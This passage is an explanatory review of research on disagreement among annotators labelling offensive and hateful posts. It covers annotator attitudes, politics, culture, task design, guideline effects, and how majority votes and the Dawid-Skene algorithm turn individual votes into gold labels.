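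Some of the disagreement came from the task. Annotators found it hard to distinguish the two types of reclamation, pride and camaraderie, and some posts used the f-word in its British sense of a cigarette. Other disagreements came from differences in what annotators knew. One took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

In interviews, seven of the annotators also differed over who had a claim to a word. The study classed one trans interviewee as an in-group annotator, but this person did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans.

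Chance and colleagues conclude that in-group annotation alone can't produce reliable labels for reclaimed language. They recruited annotators through organisations for people in AI research, gave them no training and do not claim that the results generalise. Their study does show that choosing annotators by identity is not enough to make them agree. It can't show whether community members agree more than outsiders would, because no out-group annotators rated the same posts.

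*Analytic Racecraft* (Martinez, 2024) reports a psychology experiment in which Black, Latino and White Americans rated how racist a set of anti-immigrant tweets was. Each person rated every tweet three times, so that lasting disagreements between people could be separated from inconsistency in each person's own ratings. Dolan (2025) reports in *Is psychology getting race wrong?* that White participants gave lower ratings on average, but people disagreed as much within each racial group as across the whole sample. Much of the disagreement was about which tweets were more racist than others, so differences in people's thresholds for calling a tweet racist would not explain it.

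Members of a targeted group can disagree about a post, which makes it difficult to measure annotator bias against "the targeted group's view". Suppose 60 percent of a community would report a post and 40 percent would not. The majority of a panel of three randomly chosen members would oppose reporting it 35 percent of the time. A larger panel would identify the community's majority view more reliably, but a gold label based on that view would still leave out the view of the other 40 percent.

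## Beliefs, experience, politics and culture

Beliefs may partly explain why people of the same race disagree about which tweets are racist. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and then asked about their attitudes. Of the raters, 85 percent were White and 13 percent Black; 59 percent were liberal and 29 percent conservative.

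Five of the posts were racist towards Black people but contained no swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five contained swearing but attacked nobody, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". The other five were innocuous posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The questions about attitudes formed seven scales:

- free speech: people should be allowed to say offensive things online
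- harm of hate speech: offensive language intimidates minorities and encourages discrimination
- racist beliefs: minorities demand too much and have received more than they deserve
- traditionalism: obedience, self-discipline, customs and respect for elders are important
- language purism: there is such a thing as proper English, and mistakes in it are irritating
- empathy: a tendency to imagine and share other people's feelings
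- altruism: a commitment to equality and to correcting injustice

### Strict about swearing, lenient about racism

The table gives the correlation of each scale, and of conservative politics, with how offensive people found the posts:

| | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant |
| Harm of hate speech | +0.45 | not significant |
| Free speech | −0.39 | not significant |
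| Altruism | +0.38 | not significant |
| Conservatism | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Empathy | +0.29 | not significant |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | +0.11 |

Conservatives, traditionalists and language purists were more lenient than others about racism but stricter about swearing, so calling an annotator "sensitive" means little without specifying the type of content. None of the attitudes predicted how offensive people found the posts in African American English, but annotators with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more *racist* (a correlation of 0.09). Sap and colleagues suggest that some readers recognise the author as Black and treat any mention of race as racism.

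Politics seems to matter here mainly through more specific attitudes. Conservatism and racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of what each predicts with the other held constant. For anti-Black posts, holding racist beliefs constant shrinks the correlation with conservatism from −0.37 to about −0.02, while holding conservatism constant shrinks the correlation with racist beliefs only from −0.51 to about −0.38. For posts with swearing, holding traditionalism constant shrinks the correlation with conservatism from 0.17 to about 0.05.

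The choice of posts probably inflates the largest correlation (−0.51). One item on the racist beliefs scale states that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem in the United States, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Anyone who agrees with the item largely agrees with the post, and few people call their own opinion offensive. The correlation may therefore reflect agreement with the posts as much as a high threshold for judging something racist in general.

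In a second study, Sap and colleagues imitated the usual way of building a dataset. They took 571 posts from existing collections and had 173 people provide 3,171 ratings, about six per post. They also replaced each scale with a single question. The associations were weaker than in the first study. In a regression with a random intercept for each annotator, the coefficient for racist beliefs on anti-Black posts was −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism, and conservatism no longer had a significant effect. Some weakening was to be expected, because single questions are noisier than full scales, and single ratings are noisier than averages over five posts.

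For AAE posts, however, the pattern was clearer than before. Conservatives rated them as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21), and traditionalists also rated them as more offensive. Unlike before, the posts could contain swearing and slurs. The largest gap between conservatives and liberals (0.47) was in how racist they found AAE posts with a form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Black and White annotators did not differ significantly on AAE posts in either study, although the second included only about 35 Black annotators.

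### Attitudes and the labelling of sexism

An annotator can also be strict about sexism for reasons that have little to do with feminism. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 American crowd workers label tweets aimed at seven public figures. Workers who scored high on benevolent sexism, the belief that women have special virtues and need protection, flagged more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.48). Hostile sexism had almost no relation to flagging (0.13). Moral integrity, the wish to act consistently with one's principles, was a stronger predictor than either (0.57).

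When the choice was simply hate speech or not, right-leaning workers flagged 42 percent of the tweets and left-leaning workers 29 percent. The left-leaning workers also agreed more often with the researchers' own labels, on which a specialist in anti-discrimination law had the final word. That standard counts 36 percent of the tweets as hateful. If every worker saw about that mix, the published averages imply the following rates:

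| Workers | Hateful tweets flagged | Other tweets flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 49% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Right-leaning | 56% | 34% | 0.6 |

Most of the right-leaning workers' extra flags were therefore on tweets that the specialist considered acceptable. By her standard, they had a lower threshold for flagging and were somewhat worse at telling acceptable tweets from unacceptable ones. In interviews with nine other workers, several said they flagged sparingly because they valued free speech, and one called hate speech "a thinly veiled attempt at censorship".

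Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, found that different attitudes had opposite effects on how people labelled the same posts. They had 43 people in the United Kingdom relabel 1,600 posts from two collections, with up to 23 labels per post. Compared with people with moderate scores, those high in right-wing authoritarianism (respect for authority and tradition) were more likely to label a post sexist. People high in social dominance orientation (acceptance that some groups rank above others) or hostile neosexism (which includes resentment of women's demands for equality) were less likely to do so. Jiang and colleagues note that earlier research links authoritarianism to benevolent sexism and the other two attitudes to hostile sexism. If those links hold here, their result would fit the one for benevolent sexism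 among the American workers.

The estimates are very imprecise. The odds ratio for high authoritarianism is about 14, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2 to 89, and people with *very* high authoritarianism did not differ significantly from the moderate group. Agreement among annotators was hardly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.02), so the attitudes may be better at predicting how often a person flags anything than at predicting their view of sexism.

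### Having been a target

Attacks on other people may look different to someone who has been attacked. In the largest study of this kind, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings per comment. A rating of "moderately toxic" or worse counted as a flag. The odds ratios below hold the other characteristics constant:

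| Characteristic | Odds of flagging a comment |
|---|---|
| Religion very important, compared with not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | 1.48 |
| Parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative, compared with liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman, compared with man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | 0.78 |

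The model uses each person's total number of flags and allows for extra variation between people, which avoids the error of treating every rating as independent evidence.

If someone who had never been a target of abuse had a 50 percent chance of flagging a comment, an otherwise similar person who had been a target would have a 60 percent chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with others who might be hurt. People who had witnessed abuse were less likely to flag comments than those who had not, perhaps because they had seen worse and judged new comments by comparison. Most targets have presumably also witnessed abuse, so both odds ratios apply to them. Multiplying the two ratios makes their odds of flagging a comment only 1.16 times those of people who report neither experience.

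The causal link could also run in the other direction. People with a low threshold for offence will remember more remarks as attacks on themselves, so they will report more harassment even if they have received the same messages as everyone else. This may explain the figure for targets, but it does not easily explain the one for witnesses, because people with a low threshold would also report having *witnessed* more abuse, and witnesses flagged less.

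Activists deal with abuse regularly and have thought about what counts as abuse. In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared labels from feminist and antiracist activists with those from crowd workers, and found that the crowd workers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech. Familiarity with abuse evidently doesn't always make people more likely to apply that label. The activists may have kept more closely to a definition or recognised harmless uses of words that others took as slurs. The comparison cannot show which, because activists differ from crowd workers in much more than experience.

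### The direction of the political gap

Surveys of the general public avoid some of the peculiarities of crowd-worker samples. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses 2019 surveys of 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans. Each person judged eight invented posts attacking women, Muslim immigrants, or people on the political left or right. The researchers varied the content at random, from mild discrimination to calls for killing.

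A post's content affected its hatefulness score far more than who read it. On a scale from 0 to 100, posts with extreme violence scored 42 points higher than posts with moderate discrimination. Left-leaning people scored posts 6 points higher than right-leaning people did, and women scored them 3 points higher than men did. People who said they had been targets of hate speech were no more likely than others to want a post removed or its author punished. This result doesn't directly contradict Kumar and colleagues, who asked about toxicity and used real comments, many of them borderline.

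The studies disagree about whether people on the right are stricter or more lenient:

| Study | Posts | People on the right, compared with the left |
|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, first study | Anti-Black | More lenient |
| Sap and colleagues, first study | Swearing | Stricter |
| Sap and colleagues, second study | AAE, some with slurs | Stricter |
| Kumar and colleagues | Mixed comments | No clear difference |
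| Hettiachchi and colleagues | Tweets to public figures | Stricter |
| Munzert and colleagues | Attacks on women, Muslims and political camps | More lenient |

Much of this depends on which posts were chosen. Right-leaning people were more lenient where the posts attacked minorities or women outright, and stricter where many were merely coarse. In a mixed sample the two tendencies can cancel out. Loyalty to one's own side also affects the scores. Left-leaning people in the survey gave higher scores to attacks on women, Muslims and the left, but not to attacks on the right. But when Munzert and colleagues looked only at insults and threats, which contain no policy opinion to agree with, right-leaning people still gave lower scores.

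Some people also find a post hateful without wanting it removed. About 60 percent of participants found "Women should be punched in the face" very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52 percent wanted it deleted. Germans and Americans gave similar hatefulness scores overall and differed mainly in the consequences they wanted. Germans wanted the author fined for 21 percent of the posts, and Americans for 9 percent. German law allows fines for some hateful speech, while American law protects most of it.

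### Countries and moral values

Ratings of offensiveness do differ across a wider range of countries. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited at least 500 annotators from each of eight cultural regions, covering 21 countries. All said they read and wrote English well, and each rated 40 English comments. A companion paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, gives the regional averages on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were lowest in Oceania and in the region that includes China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80), and highest in Latin America (1.13) and the Arab countries (1.19). Giving half of the annotators a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them.

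Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions.

To explain the individual differences, Davani and colleagues used a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Care and purity helped to explain the regional gaps. A person who scored one point above their country's average for care, on a five-point scale, gave ratings 0.14 points higher. The corresponding increase for purity was 0.05 points. A country's average score had no significant effect, so they conclude that people's own values matter more than their country's norms.

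That conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was 0.27, larger than the individual effect, but it was not significant (p = 0.087) in a comparison of only 21 countries. Moral values also explain little of the 39.5 percent. Judging from the published spread of ratings, individual baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points, and a one-point difference in care corresponds to only about a sixth of that. The effect is probably real, since it held in both halves of the data when Maurer and colleagues reanalysed them.

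Some of the pattern may come from how people use rating scales. One cluster of annotators agreed more strongly than any other with the statements for all six values, and most of its members came from South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. People who tend to choose the upper end of any scale would appear both to hold these values more strongly and to be more easily offended.

Language is another difficulty. Annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6 percent of comments, compared with 2 to 4 percent elsewhere. People reading a second language seem unlikely to have understood more, so some of them may have guessed.

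Regions disagreed most about comments that named a social group. One comment linked transgender athletes to feminism. The majority found it offensive in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in the other four regions. Such examples are easy to overinterpret, because a region's majority could be two people out of three. Davani and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the eight regional votes, which averaged 0.47 for comments about social groups. If those votes were yes or no, eight coin tosses per comment would give about 0.46. The regional averages rest on thousands of ratings, but a split over one comment may be due to chance in who rated it.

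CREHate, a 2024 dataset, avoids part of the language problem by comparing five countries where English is widely spoken: Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It adds posts with locally hateful terms to an existing, mostly North American collection. Labels from all five countries matched on 56.2 percent of the posts, and labels from the two countries that differed most conflicted on 26 percent. Small panels from a single country would also disagree on many of the same posts, so nationality explains less of the disagreement than these percentages suggest.

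### Correlation and cause

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be religious, conservative or harassed, so most of these findings are correlations from surveys. The order of the questions also makes the findings harder to interpret. Sap, Hettiachchi, Davani and their colleagues measured attitudes after people had rated the posts. Kumar and colleagues asked about harassment after the rating too, and acknowledge that the comments may have influenced the answers.

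Munzert and colleagues asked a random half of their participants about free speech before they judged the eight posts and the other half afterwards. Those who had just judged the posts were 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be free to express opinions that others find deeply offensive. Judging hateful posts can therefore change an attitude very similar to one that Sap and colleagues used as a predictor. If the people in Sap and colleagues' first study who found the posts worst also changed their minds most, the correlation between ratings and free-speech beliefs would be too large. An equal shift in everyone would not create a correlation, because all participants in that study read the same 15 posts.

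In another part of the survey, Munzert and colleagues varied how they introduced the task. One version described government plans to protect victims of hate speech, another described a campaign against censorship, and a third was neutral. The researchers expected the first to make people stricter and the second to make them more lenient, but both lowered hatefulness scores by 2 or 3 points out of 100. A short text probably does little to change a conviction, so this result is better evidence about the effect of reminders than about the effect of beliefs.

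The causal evidence is better for the effects of what people know and have recently seen. Participants in the same survey found later posts less hateful than the first one, which fits the idea that witnesses judge by comparison. However, they also became more inclined to delete posts. König and Heine's randomised experiment with videos about sexism shows that a viewer's threshold can move within one sitting. It tested viewers straight after the videos, so it does not show whether lasting differences between annotators arise in the same way.

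## How the question and the working conditions move the threshold

The labelling task can also move an annotator's threshold. People who read the same posts flag more or fewer of them depending on the screen layout, the question's wording and what they read just before. Two datasets can therefore have different shares of flagged posts even if their annotators are equally strict.

### Five layouts of one task

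In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowd workers to five layouts of the same task. All read the same definitions and examples, then judged whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Three workers in each layout labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Flagged as offensive | Flagged as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
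| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Random assignment makes the groups about equally strict on average, so a large gap between them must come mainly from the layout. Someone who treated the first and fourth rows as separate datasets might wrongly conclude that the second pool was stricter about hate speech. Small gaps could be due to chance differences between the groups. If individual flagging rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 6.7-point gap between the first and fourth layouts is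 well beyond that, but the 1.4-point gap between the second and third is not. Kern and colleagues report the smaller gap as highly significant, with a test statistic of 5.93, but the statistic would be less than half that even if all the labels were independent.

They call the effect "annotation sensitivity", meaning how much the labels depend on the way researchers collect them, not how easily annotators take offence.

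The single screen may have produced fewer flags because some annotators ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the two labels together may also have made annotators think harder about the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The effect was reversed in a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, where the single screen produced the highest share of offensive labels, 40.0 percent, compared with 35.4 and 33.8 percent for the two-screen versions. Researchers therefore can't correct for a layout by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

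Kern and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on the labels from each layout. On new tweets, the four classifiers trained on separate-screen labels made similar predictions about offensive language (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.86 and 0.90), while the one trained on single-screen labels agreed with them less (0.68 to 0.75). But classifiers did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so there is little sign that each layout produced its own standard.

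Language models that label posts also react to the layout of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the share flagged as offensive by an average of 5.9 points. The flagged share had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points across the designs, compared with about 3 points across the five layouts used with human annotators. The comparison is rough because the two sets of designs differed, but replacing people with a language model doesn't remove the effect of task design.

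### What annotators read beforehand

The order of the posts also affects how annotators label them. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues that found order effects in labels for hate speech and offensive language. One of the Estonian annotators, who were scoring texts for subjectivity, noticed that they tended to give lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Participants in the survey by Munzert and colleagues also found later posts less hateful than the first.

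Order effects are mostly noise if each annotator sees the posts in a different random order. They skew the labels when everyone sees the same order, because a mild post that follows several vicious ones will look milder to every annotator.

Long sessions may also lower label quality. In the two layouts where annotators went through all their tweets twice, they flagged more tweets in whichever task came first. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it. In *HateBuffer* (2025), an experiment with software meant to protect content moderators, participants in every group were more tired after the task than before. The software could paraphrase offensive wording or hide the target of a comment. Neither feature reduced fatigue, but both made the comments seem less hateful, apparently even when moderators could reveal the original text.

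A task done before rating can also make annotators stricter. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had 104 people rate deliberately ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Sixty of them first discussed a short scenario on the same theme with a chatbot, which asked about their own experience and wrote it up for them to consult while rating. Their average harm rating was 3.12, against 2.78 for the 44 people who went straight to the posts. More of the chatbot group received the immigration posts, but this doesn't explain the gap, because 25 of the 30 posts had higher ratings in that group.

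Half of the participants had direct experience of the subject, for example as migrants, and the other half were chosen because they had none. Their harm ratings did not differ significantly, so the preparation had a clearer effect than the choice of people. Some participants may have given higher ratings because they guessed that the researchers hoped for them. Munir and colleagues argue against this explanation because agreement fell after the conversations, whereas a shared guess should have raised it. This evidence is weak because alpha was close to zero in both groups (0.07 and 0.11).

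### Personal opinion or written rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgment, so the labels work like a survey of opinion. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule, so the labels express one standard the dataset's builders chose. Someone studying how people differ needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

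Many dataset creators neither ask annotators simply for their own opinions nor give them strict rules to apply. In 2017 Davidson and colleagues built the collection from which Kern and colleagues later took their tweets. They gave annotators a brief definition of hate speech, but the annotators still had to judge what a tweet's author intended. When two of those annotators disagree, it is hard to know whether they hold different opinions or one has misapplied the definition.

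Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches using 200 tweets from that collection, all of which had split the original annotators two to one. They randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement between pairs | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
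| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement. Asking the control group for an objective judgment and giving it a short definition removed none. That group also tended to disagree about the same tweets as the descriptive group, which suggests that its members still relied on their own opinions.

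A kappa of 0.78 means that annotators applied the guidelines in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the guidelines set the threshold in the right place. In the earlier notation, a good rule shrinks the personal deviations $e_j$ but leaves a common shift $b$, which now depends mostly on the people who wrote the rule.

Twitter's definition of hateful conduct, which Ross and colleagues showed to a random 25 of their 56 participants, did not reliably improve agreement either, but it did change one of the answers:

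| | With the definition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Average offensiveness, from 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Only the difference in bans was statistically significant. Twitter's definition comes from a rule about what users may not post, so a participant who decided that a tweet met it had practically decided to ban it too. People who saw the definition gave different answers to the two questions only 3.6 percent of the time. Those who did not see it called many tweets hate speech without wanting them banned. The two groups largely agreed on which tweets were worst, as the share of people calling each tweet hate speech had a correlation of 0.90 between the groups. The definition lowered the threshold for a ban but had little effect on how the tweets ranked.

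### Describing a post and judging it

People may agree that a post has the features a rule prohibits and still hesitate to say it breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with 2,000 online comments and an invented forum rule against comments that were negative about a sensitive characteristic such as race or religion, threatened someone, or used obscene language. One group of annotators never saw the rule and only marked which of the three features each comment had. The researchers counted a comment as a violation if it was marked with any of them. The other group read the rule and decided whether each comment broke it. Twenty people in each group judged every comment.

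Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but the questions about features produced more violations. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for comments. It was between 15 and 20 points in parallel experiments about school meals and about dogs in apartment buildings. (Balagopalan and colleagues call the questions about features "descriptive", but they don't mean what Röttger and colleagues mean by the word.)

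Annotators seem to have given comments the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. In signal detection theory, this would mean that fear of a false alarm raised their threshold. Part of the gap may arise simply because three questions give annotators three chances to say yes by mistake. If they do so 2 percent of the time on each question, a harmless comment will count as a violation about 6 percent of the time with three questions but only 2 percent with one. Mistakes at that rate could explain around half of the gap for comments, but only a small part of the gaps for meals and dogs.

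Missing context doesn't seem to explain the differences. The researchers told a third group of annotators that they wanted to find out whether comments were respectful, and this increased the share of comments with a significant difference from about 4 to 10 percent.

If a platform collects labels for a feature such as obscene language and then removes every post labelled as having it, it will probably remove more posts than similar annotators would if they were asked to apply the same rule.

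### Annotators who change their own labels

People change their answers even when the question and the posts stay the same. Participants in the two-week study by Abercrombie and colleagues did so about a quarter of the time. If every answer had the same chance of differing from the person's usual one, that chance would be about 15 percent. Every participant changed some labels, so a few careless people don't explain the result. Across four labelling tasks, including offensiveness, the most consistent participant repeated 81.5 percent of their labels and the least consistent repeated 67.5 percent.

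A person can change many labels without becoming stricter or more lenient. Suppose someone labels 100 posts twice and changes 26 labels. If 13 go from acceptable to offensive and 13 go the other way, the person flags as many posts as before. If all 26 go from acceptable to offensive, the person's threshold for offence has dropped. The published figures give the number of changes but not their direction, so they show that annotators are inconsistent but not whether their thresholds moved.

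Earlier studies of other labelling tasks found that people contradict themselves more the longer they wait before labelling the same items again. This could be because their standards gradually change or because they forget their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues also suggest that events such as the #MeToo movement may shift a whole population's values. Annotators might then agree with each other as much as before while contradicting their own earlier labels, and the usual agreement figures would not show the change. In an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, the team found only 56 that measured whether annotators agreed with themselves.

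### What instructions can and cannot remove

Detailed instructions can remove much of the disagreement that arises when annotators have to set the threshold themselves, and they probably also make each annotator more consistent. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, pairs of annotators with detailed guidelines disagreed about only 6.3 percent of the tweets, whereas participants in the two-week study disagreed with themselves about 25.6 percent of the time. The tweets were different, but both teams had chosen ones that earlier annotators disagreed about.

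This works only if annotators follow the instructions. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson, 2025), two groups of 53 crowd workers judged the sentiment of 252 ambiguous sentences, one with minimal instructions and the other with detailed ones. The detailed instructions did not significantly improve agreement, either between people or between one person's repeated answers. Participants' comments suggest that many fell back on shortcuts. Judging sentiment is a different task from judging offence, but the result suggests that longer instructions may not produce more consistent labels.

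Even when annotators follow the same rule, they label some posts differently, partly because no rule covers every post and they must use their own judgment on the rest. A rule against insulting a group also doesn't help an annotator who misses a coded insult or misreads a dialect. In a 2019 experiment, telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect reduced racial bias in the labels but did not eliminate it.

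Shared definitions don't prevent the layout from affecting the labels. The five groups in the experiment by Kern and colleagues all had the same definitions and could reread them at any time. The researchers suggest using several layouts within a dataset, so that the labels don't all depend on one. Comparisons between annotators who worked under the same conditions are safer, although a layout could still affect some groups of people more than others.

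## From individual votes to one label

Two careful annotators can disagree about a borderline post, but most datasets keep only one label for it. In the earlier Rasch example, a strict annotator flagged such a post with probability 0.73 and a lenient one with probability 0.27. The gold label therefore depends on how many annotators of each kind the dataset's builders recruited and how they combined the votes.

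### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose 70 percent of a large pool is strict, the rest is lenient, and the builders choose annotators at random for each post. The probability that a single vote on a borderline post is a flag is then

$$f = 0.7\times0.73+0.3\times0.27=0.592$$

A majority of three votes flags the post if all three are flags or exactly two are:

$$f^3+3f^2(1-f)\approx0.64$$

If only 30 percent of the pool is strict, $f$ is 0.408 and the majority flags the post 36 percent of the time. Adding votes drives the two pools further apart:

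| Votes on the post | Flagged by a pool that is 70% strict | Flagged by a pool that is 30% strict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 101 | 97% | 3% |

Extra votes make labels more consistent within a pool of annotators. Two panels of three from the same pool give a borderline post the same label 54 percent of the time, while two panels of 101 do so 94 percent of the time. But extra votes also make panels from the two different pools disagree more often, from 54 percent of the time with three votes to 94 percent with 101. As votes are added, the label depends less on which annotators happened to read the post and more on the outlook of their pool.

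The mix matters much less for clear cases. With three votes, the mild post from the Rasch example is flagged about 2 percent of the time in the stricter pool and 1 percent in the other. For the vicious post, the figures are about 99 and 98 percent. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) provides some evidence that most gold labels are stable in practice. When new annotators relabelled a sample from OffensEval, a widely used collection of offensive tweets, only 6.4 percent of the labels changed, and half of those changes were for the tweets with the lowest agreement.

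### Other ways to count the votes

*SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) reports that OffensEval's builders called in a third annotator only when the first two disagreed. This gives the same labels as a majority vote of three on every item, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

Rules other than majority voting give different results. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets on hate speech and related abuse. Builders used a simple majority to decide the labels in 48 of them, called in additional annotators for 27, and discarded disputed posts in nine. Discarding disputed posts can strengthen the skew. If the builders in the example above kept only posts with unanimous votes, they would lose 72 percent of the borderline ones. The stricter pool would have flagged 75 percent of the rest, compared with 64 percent under majority voting.

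The rule for combining votes can change a dataset more than the choice of annotator pool. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, three crowd workers labelled each tweet. Pairs of workers agreed 72 percent of the time, and the majority found 14 percent of the tweets hateful. All three workers flagged fewer than 4 percent. These figures imply that the workers split two to one on about 42 percent of the tweets, and that at least one worker flagged about 45 percent. The same votes could therefore have produced a dataset that was about 45 percent, 14 percent or less than 4 percent hateful, depending on whether the label required one, two or three votes. Under the majority rule, roughly three quarters of the tweets labelled hateful had one dissenting vote.

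### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

A majority vote counts a flag from a strict annotator the same as a flag from someone who rarely uses the label. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that weights votes by each person's record. They designed it to combine doctors' diagnoses, as *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) recounts, and it became the model for many later methods.

The algorithm assumes that every post has a hidden true label. It describes annotator $j$ by the two error rates that Wich and colleagues used: $p_j$, the probability of flagging a harmless post, and $o_j$, the probability of passing an offensive one. Wich and colleagues calculated these rates from gold labels. Dawid and Skene's algorithm has none, so it alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

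1. Give each post a provisional probability $q$ of being offensive, such as the share of its annotators who flagged it.
2. Estimate everyone's error rates from these probabilities. If a post has $q=0.7$, a flag on it counts as 0.7 of a correct flag and 0.3 of a false alarm. The average of $q$ over all posts gives $\pi$, the estimated share of offensive posts.
3. Recalculate each post's $q$ from its votes and the new error rates:

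$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\;\prod_{j\text{ flagged}}\frac{1-o_j}{p_j}\;\prod_{j\text{ passed}}\frac{o_j}{1-p_j}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then label a post offensive if its $q$ is above 0.5.

In step 3, a vote counts for more if that annotator casts it much more often on one kind of post than on the other. Suppose the algorithm has found that a fifth of the posts are offensive. Strict annotators flag 90 percent of the offensive posts and 40 percent of the harmless ones, while lenient annotators flag 50 percent and 5 percent. A strict annotator's flag then multiplies the odds that a post is offensive by only 2.25, and a lenient annotator's flag multiplies them by 10. Both posts below received two flags out of three:

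| Votes | Majority label | Probability of being offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Two strict annotators flag, one lenient annotator passes | Offensive | 0.40 |
| One strict and one lenient annotator flag, another lenient annotator passes | Offensive | 0.75 |

The algorithm overturns the first label and keeps the second. It can therefore discount consistent differences in strictness between annotators, so a post is no longer labelled offensive just because two strict annotators read it.

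The "truth" it recovers still comes from the pool. Take 100 posts and ten annotators who read all of them. Strict annotators flag the worst 40 posts, lenient ones flag the worst 20, and nobody makes a slip. Everyone agrees about 80 of the posts, so the result depends on the 20 in between:

| Pool | The 20 disputed posts | How the algorithm describes the other three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Seven strict, three lenient | Offensive | The lenient ones miss half of all offensive posts |
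| Three strict, seven lenient | Harmless | The strict ones flag a quarter of all harmless posts |

In each pool, the algorithm attributes no errors to the larger group and many to the smaller one. Only the number of annotators in each group changes between the rows; the posts and the annotators' habits stay the same.

This happens because the algorithm treats agreement as evidence of truth. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the algorithm assumes annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and that each annotator behaves the same way throughout. If seven people independently flag the same post, they are unlikely all to be wrong. But strict annotators flag the same borderline posts because they share a low threshold, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. The assumption of constant behaviour also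 fails for the people in Sap and colleagues' study who were strict about swearing and lenient about racism.

Xu and Jurgens (2026) add in *Beyond Consensus* that such methods can perform poorly when labels are sparse. If an annotator reads 17 posts and about a fifth are offensive, the algorithm has only three or four posts from which to estimate that annotator's miss rate.

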